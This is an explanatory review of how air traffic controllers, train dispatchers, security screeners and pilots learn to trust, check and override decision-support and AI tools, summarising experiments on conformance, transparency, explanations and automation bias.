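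The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that often fail in transport. The first is that *h* is the same whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. A controller who rejects a safe heading because it differs from the one they would have chosen (low conformance) usually has several other safe headings available, so the rejection may do very little harm. The second is that all errors are equally bad. The operator who accepts 90% of right advice corrects 16 errors and adds 19, but this still reduces total harm if the corrected errors would have done at least 1.2 times as much harm, on average, as the added ones.

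Calibrated trust can improve results even if the operator gets no better at spotting errors. Suppose the tool is right 98% of the time on dry days and 80% on wet ones, and a dispatcher who scrutinises its advice accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice. If the dispatcher does this every day, the dispatcher and tool together are right 94.7% of the time. If the dispatcher accepts everything on dry days and scrutinises the advice only on wet ones, this rises to 95.8%.

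Experimenters measure quantities close to *r* and *w*. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the fraction of incorrect AI answers that the person switches to, which is close to 1 − *w*, and under-reliance as the fraction of correct AI answers that the person does not switch to, which is close to 1 − *r*.

The overall share of advice that people accept is a much worse guide. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, and that one way to identify excessive reliance is to check whether people accept advice more often than it is right. By that standard, the operator who outperforms the tool relies on it too much, accepting 96.1% of its recommendations when 95% are correct. The operator who does worse than the tool accepts only 88.5%, which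 does not count as excessive. An airline or railway that logged only acceptance rates could therefore retrain the operator who outperforms the tool instead of the one who does worse.

### How UK controllers learn where a tool is weak

Some air traffic controllers already adjust their trust to the situation, much as the dispatcher does on wet days. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report on an ethnography of UK air traffic control, in which researchers watch people at their normal work and talk to them about it. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and recorded discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The research is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft.

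Controllers already have tools that predict conflicts. One controller said that when an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never real, and that the skill was in ruling those out. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but remembered being caught out in certain situations and watched it more carefully there. They may have been describing different tools, but neither trusted or distrusted a tool as a whole. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between situations of higher and lower trust "trust contours".

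A tool that is wrong half the time about climbing aircraft can still be worth having, because dismissing a false alert may take only a few seconds, while missing a real conflict could be disastrous. But more alerts take more time to dismiss, and the first controller also complained of being overloaded by them.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers find these boundaries. They remember cases in which a tool misled them or a colleague, and when in doubt they compare its output with what their other tools show. They are trained never to base a decision on a tool alone. They also use their knowledge of how the tool works. The conflict detector, for instance, bases its predictions on the clearances controllers have issued, so a controller who has decided on a descent but not yet issued it could expect an alert to disappear once the pilot has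 the new clearance.

Much of this knowledge spreads by word of mouth. Controllers work in "watches", groups that share shifts, and swap tips about the tools. Different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways. Lee and See recommend that training take account of gossip, so that operators' beliefs about a tool match what it can do. This seems wise, because a watch could keep warning newcomers about a fault long after an update had fixed it, since nobody would have much reason to check.

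Controllers adjust to each other in a similar way. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid about how an aircraft will pass from one block of airspace to the next, and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. They are more cautious with newly qualified colleagues and spell out what they intend. They start with a minimum level of trust in any qualified colleague and adjust it with experience.

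Controllers can tolerate imperfect tools partly because they can work around faults they anticipate. Lee and See report that, in earlier experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Researchers' estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting.

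Procter and Rouncefield consider two ways of using AI agents: an agent could control the traffic while a controller supervises and intervenes, or the controller could stay in charge and receive recommendations. They think an agent can be useful without being perfect, but argue that in both cases the controller needs to judge whether a proposed action is appropriate. This requires training in the agent's strengths and weaknesses, and an agent whose behaviour is transparent enough for controllers to learn when to be careful. They also want displays that help people adjust their trust in real time, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting themselves.

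These conclusions are inferred from older technology. No controller in the study was using an agent, and Procter and Rouncefield acknowledge that the details of how agents might enter service are still open. Observing controllers with their present tools cannot show whether they would recognise a pattern in a learned model's failures, or whether their knowledge of the model would still hold after engineers retrained it.

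The controllers were also well placed to learn. They saw many alerts and, because they were directing the traffic themselves, could often find out within minutes whether an alert was real. If an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor sees 200 decisions per shift, the supervisor would see about one error every 50 shifts, far too few to learn where the agent is weak. Controllers supervising such an agent would have to learn its weaknesses from simulators and shared records.

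Controllers in the study said they could weed out spurious alerts from their present tools, and they probably can. But an ethnography does not measure how many real conflicts they dismiss or how many false alerts they act on, so the study gives no values for *r* and *w*.

### Judging an AI that looks for people on the track

How operators weigh the failures they see also affects what they learn about a tool. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested this in three experiments, each with 33 laypeople from a university participant pool in Dresden. Participants looked at 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. There was no AI, and Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control which people it "missed". Participants learned from an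 instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. For each sequence, they rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job and explained why.

In the experiment that included only misses, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone. It fell to 66.2 when the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, and to 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. The position of the missed person made the biggest difference. When the person was hard to see, the rating was 36.3 if they were on the track less than 40 metres from the train, and 81.9 if they were off the track and more than 80 metres away. The other two experiments produced similar gaps, from 38.3 to 80.1 and from 44.8 to 84.9.

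False alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest with nobody in it, were rated more favourably than misses, averaging 78.8 against 65.3. This was largely because the misses included people on the track. For people and objects off the track and at least 40 metres away, false alarms and misses received similar ratings.

Brief failures also had a large effect on participants' ratings. Ratings were not significantly lower when the AI missed a person in all ten images than when it missed them in three, although participants were more forgiving when it missed them in only two. When the AI missed people in plain sight, participants rated the whole sequence 53.9 but its individual images 69.0 on average. This fits Lee and See's observation that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour.

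The participants were partly rating the AI on a task it had not been given. This is a problem for a safety audit, because two detectors that each miss 1% of people could get very different ratings if one happened to miss people close to the train. However, someone deciding whether to rely on a detector can reasonably care more about dangerous misses, and the override calculation is cruder than the participants' ratings because it counts all errors equally.

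Even so, the participants may have misjudged the danger. A train travelling at 100 km/h needs several hundred metres to stop, so it usually can't avoid hitting a person who is 40 metres away. Detecting that person much earlier could save them, yet participants gave a milder rating, 62.3, when the AI missed someone on the track more than 80 metres away.

These ratings measure perceived performance, not trust, and participants never had to rely on the AI. The image set was also small, and sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, so the effects of crowding and danger are hard to separate. Müller expects experts would have given quite different ratings. AI specialists might pay more attention to what the system could do, and railway specialists might focus even more on danger. Train drivers also judge danger from people's actions and body language, which the lay participants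 seldom mentioned. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that near misses on the track would strongly affect drivers' ratings too, but not that their ratings would be the same.

### Trust ratings and what operators do

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice, meaning whether people could tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They argue that trust ratings do not show this. Twenty of the studies used novices, so this section also considers two 2025 experiments with professionals.

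Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In a computer simulation, each aviator had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks whenever they liked, and sometimes a prompt suggested doing so. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with 90%. They filled in a trust questionnaire before the trials and another after each one, while the software recorded what they did.

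Neither the two questionnaires nor the automation's reliability predicted how much of the time the aviators left it on. The task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities for each task (17 aviators times four trials), they chose to hand over resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Each additional 10% of automation use added about one point to the task score.

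The aviators may have been sensible to use a tool that was right 70% of the time as much as one that was right 90% of the time, even though this looks like poor calibration. If an aviator handling four tasks at once would get one of them right only 60% of the time, either tool is worth switching on. Good calibration would then mean watching the 70% tool more closely, which time switched on does not measure. The aviators did not report a lower workload when they used automation more, which Ranes and colleagues interpret as a sign that they kept monitoring it.

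The sample was also small. With only 17 people, a simple comparison would have a good chance of detecting a correlation between trust and reliance only if it were about 0.6 or higher, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is still a reason not to use a questionnaire as a substitute for records of behaviour.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 airport security screeners and analysed results from 99. The screeners searched X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, with help from a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around anything suspicious. It flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags, another only on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third on both.

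All three groups of screeners gave the detector a trust score of about 3 out of 7, with no significant differences. But the group whose wrong alarms always came with a gun or knife elsewhere followed fewer of those alarms than the other groups did. In every group, screeners followed right alarms far more often than wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart quite well despite their low trust. A survey alone would not have shown either result.

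However, recognising a wrong alarm was not always enough to find a knife. Screeners missed more knives when some or all of the wrong alarms pointed to the wrong part of a bag, and detection rates differed by about eight percentage points between the groups. In the override calculation, a misplaced frame can lower *h*, because a screener who correctly dismisses it may still stop searching too soon. A wrong recommendation can similarly mislead people choosing an action.

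Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag the detector flags to a second search, where staff can test it for traces of explosives or open it. They expect newer scanners to raise so few false alarms that this would need no extra staff. The first screener would no longer decide whether an alarm was real, but would still search every image for guns, knives and any bombs the detector had missed.

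## Whether operators understand what a tool tells them

To tell a tool's wrong recommendations from its right ones, an operator usually has to understand something about them. There are several things to understand, however, and a display that helps with one may not help with another. Suppose a tool predicts a conflict between aircraft A and B, and recommends turning A 15 degrees to the right. A controller might understand:

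- the output, meaning which aircraft to turn, how far, and when it can return to its route
- the reason, which is that the turn takes A safely behind B, while a left turn would bring it close to a third aircraft
- the limits of the advice, which assumes that B will hold its speed and may be wrong if B slows down.

The controller needs only the output to carry out the recommendation. Knowing the reason lets the controller compare the turn with other solutions, and knowing the tool's limits lets the controller judge when to check. A researcher could test each kind of understanding directly by asking controllers to restate the recommendation, predict what the tool would recommend without the third aircraft, and pick out the bad recommendations from a mixed set. Most of the studies below instead asked controllers whether they understood, or measured how much advice they accepted.

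### Transparency, explanation and conformance

Transparency is the extent to which a tool shows the basis for its output. An explanation, such as a sentence or diagram, is one way to provide transparency and is meant to make that basis understandable. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that showing more is not the same as explaining more. A tool could display all the workings of a neural network without helping an air traffic controller. It could also state that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes without revealing how it worked this out. EASA's definition of explainability also requires the information to come at the right time and in the right amount of detail.

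Conformance is how closely a tool's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, Bonelli, Borst and colleagues use conformance and transparency to describe four kinds of tool. They did this work for MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022.

| | Tool shows little of its grounds | Tool shows its grounds |
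|---|---|---|
| Solution differs from the controller's | "Stupid AI": strange advice for no visible reason | "Peculiar AI": strange advice for a visible reason |
| Solution matches the controller's | "Confusing AI": expected advice for no visible reason | "Perfect AI": expected advice for a visible reason |

These names fit only if the controller's own solution is right. Suppose a controller would turn A to the right but has not noticed a thunderstorm there. A tool that also recommends turning right, with a diagram showing that the turn keeps A clear of other traffic, counts as "perfect". But the advice is wrong, and the agreement makes the controller less likely to check again. The "confusing" tool gives the same bad advice without the diagram. The "peculiar" tool recommends turning left and shows the storm, which gives the controller a reason to accept the better solution. The "stupid"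 tool also recommends turning left but gives no reason, so the controller may well reject this good advice.

Suppose the controller knows about the storm and wants to turn left, but the tool has no weather data and recommends turning right. If the display shows that the advice is based only on traffic, the controller can reject it with confidence. Without that information, the controller may waste time wondering what the tool has detected. In both examples, transparency matters most when the tool's advice differs from the controller's judgement, but a match between the two does not show that either is right.

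### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland unknowingly received some of their own earlier solutions as machine advice. The experiment was part of the European project MUFASA and was first published in 2014. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. About three weeks later they met the same conflicts again, in airspace that the researchers had rotated and relabelled to disguise it. This time a supposed automated aid recommended a solution, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own solutions. The other half were a colleague's different solutions, which also worked.

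The controllers accepted 192 of 256 replays of their own solutions (75.0%) and 145 of 256 solutions from colleagues (56.6%). They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9. Switching the aid between management by consent and management by exception made no detectable difference, probably because few recommendations ran out of time.

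Both sets of advice resolved the conflicts, so the gap of 18 percentage points does not reflect a difference in safety. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment measured how often controllers accept right advice (*r* in the override calculation) but not how often they reject wrong advice (*w*).

Traffic had almost as large an effect as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that, under time pressure, they may not have fully evaluated the advice, which could explain the higher acceptance.

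The controllers also rejected 64 (25%) of the replays of their own solutions. The researchers had told them that every recommendation would work but might not be the best, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Even so, the rejection rate is surprising. One likely reason is that people do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Westin later found that controllers who faced a conflict four times were consistent about the broad approach, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but not about details such as the direction and size of a turn. If a controller turns an aircraft right on three occasions and left on the fourth, they may not recognise a replay of the fourth as their own.

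This makes rejection rates hard to interpret. The Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of what they themselves had done a few weeks earlier, so an air traffic service whose staff reject a quarter of a tool's recommendations may be wrong to conclude that the tool is poor or badly explained.

Another possible reason is that the controllers disliked taking advice from a machine. Westin tested this by giving five experienced Swedish controllers advice labelled as coming from either automation or another controller. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no room for the label to affect acceptance. In a questionnaire, they slightly preferred the human adviser and rated its solutions as more like their own, although the two advisers' solutions were equivalent. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and Westin reports that none inspected the conflict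 before accepting, so a 95% acceptance rate can evidently include a good deal of advice that nobody has judged.

A third experiment tested whether a more transparent display would help. Nine Swedish trainees used two versions of a diagram that appears around an aircraft and marks the headings that would cause a conflict. The simpler version showed these headings only for the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version covered every speed the aircraft could fly and drew a triangular no-go area for each nearby aircraft, which made it easier to see where the danger came from.

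The trainees accepted 72.2% of recommendations with each version. They accepted 14 of 18 that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. In questionnaires, they said the fuller diagram helped them better understand why the tool had suggested a solution, but they found it more cluttered.

The fuller diagram may also have changed what the trainees wanted to do. They tended to use more speed changes with it, probably because it showed which speeds were safe. The "personal" advice was based on solutions they had produced with the simpler diagram, so it may no longer have matched their preferences. A company that trains a tool to imitate its controllers could face the same problem whenever it redesigns their screens.

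### What a tool that copies its user can add

Controllers may accept advice from a tool that copies them whether or not the advice is right. Their greater acceptance of personal advice in the Shannon experiment therefore does not show that such advice supports them better.

Suppose a train dispatcher choosing which of two trains goes first picks the better order 90% of the time. A tool that imitates this dispatcher perfectly makes the same mistakes, so a dispatcher who accepts all of its advice is still right 90% of the time.

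Suppose another tool is also right 90% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the dispatcher's. In 100 decisions, the two agree on 82, of which 81 are right and one is wrong. They disagree on the other 18, and each is right in nine of them. If the dispatcher picks the right answer in two-thirds of these disagreements, that adds 12 right decisions, for a total of 93. The dispatcher accepts only 91% of this tool's advice but makes better decisions with it.

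The improvement comes entirely from the dispatcher resolving disagreements better than chance. A dispatcher who guessed would be right in nine of the 18, for a total of 90, which is no better than working alone. So when a tool and its user reach different answers, the tool is more useful if it helps the user see which answer is right.

Some conformance is still desirable. A tool that its users always reject achieves nothing, and Westin argues that personalised advice may be most useful while a new tool is gaining acceptance. Conformance also saves time when several solutions are equally good and the controller has a favourite. A tool that has learned a dispatcher's usual choices could catch an occasional slip, because it would recommend what the dispatcher normally does, but for the same reason it would not catch a bad habit. Westin similarly warns that personalised systems can raise acceptance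 and trust regardless of how well they perform.

This concern remains in newer work. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, treats personalisation as promising but notes a related weakness in systems that learn to drive by imitating people. Human drivers do not always behave ideally, and their records may include few examples of rare situations, such as recovering from a mistake. Controllers' records could have the same problem, since conflicts rarely go badly wrong.

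### Personal advice that did not seem personal

The MAHALO project tested conformance and transparency together in trials in Italy and Sweden in 2021–22. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the trials in detail. The researchers recruited 34 controllers and excluded two whose data were faulty, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

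Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and recommended turns to resolve conflicts. The recommendations came from a personal model of that controller, a group model trained on many controllers' solutions, or an optimised model designed to avoid conflicts with little deviation from the route, regardless of controllers' preferences. The simplest of three displays showed the recommended heading as a line, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also added a text explanation that included the target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of model and display, each in two different conflicts.

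The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions but had too few examples for it to learn reliably. Instead, they built the personal models synthetically by looking for patterns in how each controller had solved the same conflict six times. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the pair.

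The conformance results differed from one conflict to the next. The table shows the agreement ratings. The minimum separation in this kind of airspace is five nautical miles.

| Trial and conflict | Separation targeted by optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, compared with personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
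| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, compared with group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, compared with optimised |

Controllers did not agree significantly more with the personal advice than with both alternatives in any of the four conflicts. In the first Italian conflict, they rated the optimised advice as closer than the personal advice to what they would have done. This suggests that the personal models did not capture their preferences very well, so the trials are a weak test of what a good personal model could do. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and kept the aircraft fairly close together, while in Sweden it came late and kept them much further apart. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

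The 2025 survey suggests that the difficulty extends beyond MAHALO. Controllers differ in their strategies and in how closely they stick to them, though more experienced controllers seem more consistent. Personal models may therefore be easier to build for experienced controllers than for trainees.

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, and controllers tended to respond less favourably when they saw more information. Westin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the fuller displays revealed the tool's target separation, so controllers could see when it differed from the separation they preferred.

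The researchers split the controllers into those whose usual separation was close to the optimised target and those whose usual separation was further from it. With the fullest display in Italian conflict B, the typical controller in the closer group left the planned separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. This is some evidence that transparency helped people act on a real difference of opinion, but it is not firm. The groups had only seven to nine members. Of the 84 possible comparisons, eleven looked significant, when about four would by chance, and one of the eleven ran the other way.

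If the explanation is right, lower acceptance can be a sign that a display works. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project, states that transparency should increase acceptance of good advice and reduce acceptance of poor advice. The trials could not test this because they varied how well the advice matched the controllers' preferences, not whether it was safe.

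The ratings of understanding are also hard to interpret, because they may partly reflect how familiar a solution looks. Controllers rated how well they could understand why the tool had suggested a solution. In each of the Swedish conflicts, they gave lower or more mixed ratings to the kind of advice they agreed with least.

*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* also found that transparency had no significant effect on acceptance or workload. It compared a display that stated the variables behind the tool's advice with one that let people infer them. The 16 participants were split into two groups of about eight, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. Both studies give reason to doubt that transparency reliably increases acceptance, but neither shows that it is useless.

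### Explanations and the time to read them

The clearest evidence that an explanation can hinder operators comes from another European project, ARTIMATION. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people, about half experienced controllers and half students near the end of their training. The tool used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of routes, keeps mostly the better ones, and changes and combines them to look for improvements.

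Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading up to a conflict, then studied the tool's solution for 30 to 60 seconds. The plain display showed the new routes and the instructions to give. A heat map added the areas where the algorithm had found safe and unsafe routes. A storyboard instead showed the solution step by step, together with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

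Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding the solution and one about understanding why the tool had generated it. The average ratings were:

| | Plain display | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, easier conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand, harder conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Reason understood, easier conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
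| Reason understood, harder conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations seem to have made the output harder to understand without making the reason any clearer. Hurter and colleagues merged the two statements for their main statistical test, which hides this contrast. The merged score was significantly higher for the plain display than for the storyboard. The averages in the table need some caution because they are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests they may cover only nine of the 21 participants.

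Participants also found the plain display the most acceptable overall, but their trust did not differ significantly between displays. In discussions afterwards, all the experienced controllers preferred the plain display, mainly because it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Some students liked the heat map because it left them free to work out their own solution. Students were also more likely than the controllers to say they doubted themselves when a recommendation differed from their solution. This doubt could be useful when the student is wrong, but it could also lead them to abandon a good solution.

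The content of an explanation matters as well as its length. Fennedy and colleagues report that ARTIMATION also tried bar charts of the factors behind a predicted take-off delay, but controllers criticised the charts for not showing why those factors mattered to their work.

Whether operators understand a tool seems to depend partly on how much time they have. In the TAPAS project, which reported in 2022, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two tools with Spanish operational staff (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*). Flow managers used one the day before the flights to help prevent overcrowded airspace. The other helped controllers resolve conflicts up to ten minutes ahead.

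The planning tool treated each flight as an agent that chose how long to wait on the ground. Its explanations came from a decision tree (a series of simple tests on the data) trained to imitate the agents' decisions. The flow managers valued being able to trace a solution down to single flights. They had no use during operations for a record of every step in the calculation, though they thought it might help in training and certification. They preferred to see what a solution would do to each block of airspace, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect.

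This kind of explanation can also be wrong even when the decision tree gives the same answer as the model that made the decision. The tree is a simplified copy of that model and may reach the answer for different reasons.

The tool for resolving conflicts had no separate explanations. It listed the conflicts, how serious they were, and possible instructions ranked by how likely they were to work. Controllers said this was enough, and that they would prefer to see a single solution by default, with others available on request. They tended to accept solutions that worked even if they would have done something else. Valle and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation for this task, and that people learn to trust a tool by using it. For example, flow managers already rely on a European algorithm that allocates delays, although they cannot see how it works.

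This is a reasonable case for showing consequences instead of reasons. A controller who can see where both aircraft will be in five minutes may not need to know how the tool chose the turn. But the preview depends on the tool's assumptions, so if the tool has the wrong speed for aircraft B, the preview will show a safe gap that does not exist. If serious errors are rare, controllers may not discover such weaknesses through experience either.

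Interviews from 2025 support the idea that controllers want explanations mainly when they have time. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine an AI tool that resolved conflicts in a busy sector. All eight wanted explanations when writing reports, seven wanted them when explaining a decision to a supervisor, and six had a strong need for them when learning from the tool or comparing similar cases that it had treated differently. They were less likely to want an explanation when they agreed with the tool. This saves time, but they would also be less likely to check the tool when they were making the same mistake as it was.

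Some designers already separate detailed explanations from live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent whose history controllers can replay step by step. The replay shows each conflict, the strategy the agent chose and how its plan changed. The designers intend it for training and for review after a simulation. Controllers could use it to learn where the agent is weak before they have to rely on it.

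### Seeing where a tool goes wrong

Few of these experiments tested whether people could recognise a mistake. In some TAPAS runs, the tool malfunctioned while resolving conflicts automatically. The controllers noticed every time and took over, though Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained staff. A malfunction may also be easier to notice than a single plausible but poor recommendation.

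*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It reports preliminary findings from Project Bluebird, in which controllers watched two of the project's AI agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that, by the agent's assessment, limited what the selected one could safely do. Controllers had helped to choose this design, which matches how they think about traffic.

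The display let the controllers diagnose some errors. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. It treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers dismissed as "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. The controllers could see that Hawk was being too cautious and why. In another case, they could see that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, but they could not work out why.

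The other agent, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together and displays them. Controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found them harder to interpret, because they had to follow Falcon's plans for many flights at once. More transparency did not necessarily increase their trust in either agent. Controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and one described becoming "a lot more negative" when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

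These controllers were observing and did not have to manage the traffic, so they had more time to examine the displays than they would at work. The study also does not measure how many of the agents' mistakes they missed. But it shows that controllers used a display to find specific faults, which acceptance rates and ratings of understanding cannot show.

Procter and colleagues want displays better suited to complex agents like Falcon. Without such displays, an agent like Hawk would be preferable under Lee and See's argument for simpler tools that people understand.

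## Recommending an answer or supporting the person's reasoning

Whether people check advice for faults depends partly on when they receive it. A decision support tool can propose an answer as soon as it detects a problem, wait until someone asks for one, or let the person build a plan and then show them its consequences.

The same software can recommend an answer at once, recommend one on request, or help the dispatcher plan. For the late intercity, a tool that recommends at once would show "hold the local" alongside the conflict on the train dispatcher's screen. A tool that recommends only on request would first show just the conflict. The dispatcher might then ask for a solution in which no train waits more than four minutes, and the tool would recommend holding the intercity, because the local would have to wait five. A planning tool would let the dispatcher drag the trains into either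 order and show the total passenger delay each order causes.

An immediate recommendation takes the least effort to use, but Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that it pushes people to reason backward. The dispatcher starts from "hold the local" and looks for problems with it, instead of starting from the two trains and working out what to do. Someone who reasons backward may never think of a fact the tool left out, such as a sticking door.

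### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

Following advice that turns out to be wrong does not by itself show bias. If a tool is right 95% of the time and nothing on the screen or the radio suggests a mistake, a dispatcher who accepts "hold the local" has made a reasonable decision, even if the intercity breaks down a minute later. The decision is much harder to defend if the dispatcher had just heard about the sticking door.

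Contradictory information can also be too weak to justify rejecting the advice. Of 1,000 recommendations from this tool, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If drivers report a minor fault in 30 of the wrong cases and 45 of the right ones, the advice is right in 45 of the 75 cases with a report, or 60%. The dispatcher should check the advice if there is time, but rejecting it without checking would usually be a mistake. If drivers report a fault in the same 30 wrong cases but only 10 of the right ones, the advice is right in only 10 of 40 cases, and accepting it unchecked is hard to defend.

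Comparing what people decide from the same data with and without a recommendation is more informative than counting the wrong recommendations they accept, because that count alone does not measure automation bias.

### Four flights and three versions of one tool

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, made this comparison with 30 airline pilots. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. They used an experimental tool to change the route of a flight that had already taken off and had bad weather ahead. All the pilots could see the same maps of storms, cloud and wind, and the tool calculated the fuel and time for any route. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

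- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the tool filled in the details.
- The on-request version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, and also displayed a suggested route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

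Each pilot trained for about an hour and a half and then worked through the same four flights, thinking aloud.

The researchers designed one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the tool would give poor advice. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's limit of 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was safer, though it had some turbulence. Summer storms in Texas are very changeable, and the two storms could have merged, but the tool treated the forecast as certain. This failure is an example of brittleness, the tendency of a tool to fail in situations that its designers or data did not cover.

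The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| San Antonio flight: explored more than one general direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet flight: chose the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland to Northbrook flight: explored more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |

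Smith and colleagues stress that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference was four pilots versus one, which is weak evidence by itself. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise about 30% of the time if the two designs were equally good.

There are better reasons to take the result seriously. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) explain that they included this flight to test whether an automatic suggestion would stop pilots from using their own knowledge of uncertain forecasts, and the result was in the direction they had suspected. The differences on the Portland flight were also statistically significant, and the pilots' comments help explain how the suggestion influenced them.

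In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. They analysed both professions and found that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. However, the fourfold difference comes from the pilots alone.

### What the pilots looked at

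On the Portland flight, the sensible choice was to go north of a line of storms. Pilots who sketched their route had to decide, waypoint by waypoint, where to turn back towards the destination. At one waypoint, they could see that turning early would take them close to the storm's forecast position, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Six of the ten chose a wider detour than the tool would have suggested, and only two chose the tool's route.

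Most pilots who received a route from the tool judged it on the national map, where it looked clear of the weather. Only half of those with the automatic version displayed the waypoints and airways, while everyone in the sketching group did. The suggestion did no harm in this case because the route was reasonable, but it removed the step where other pilots noticed that the forecast might be wrong.

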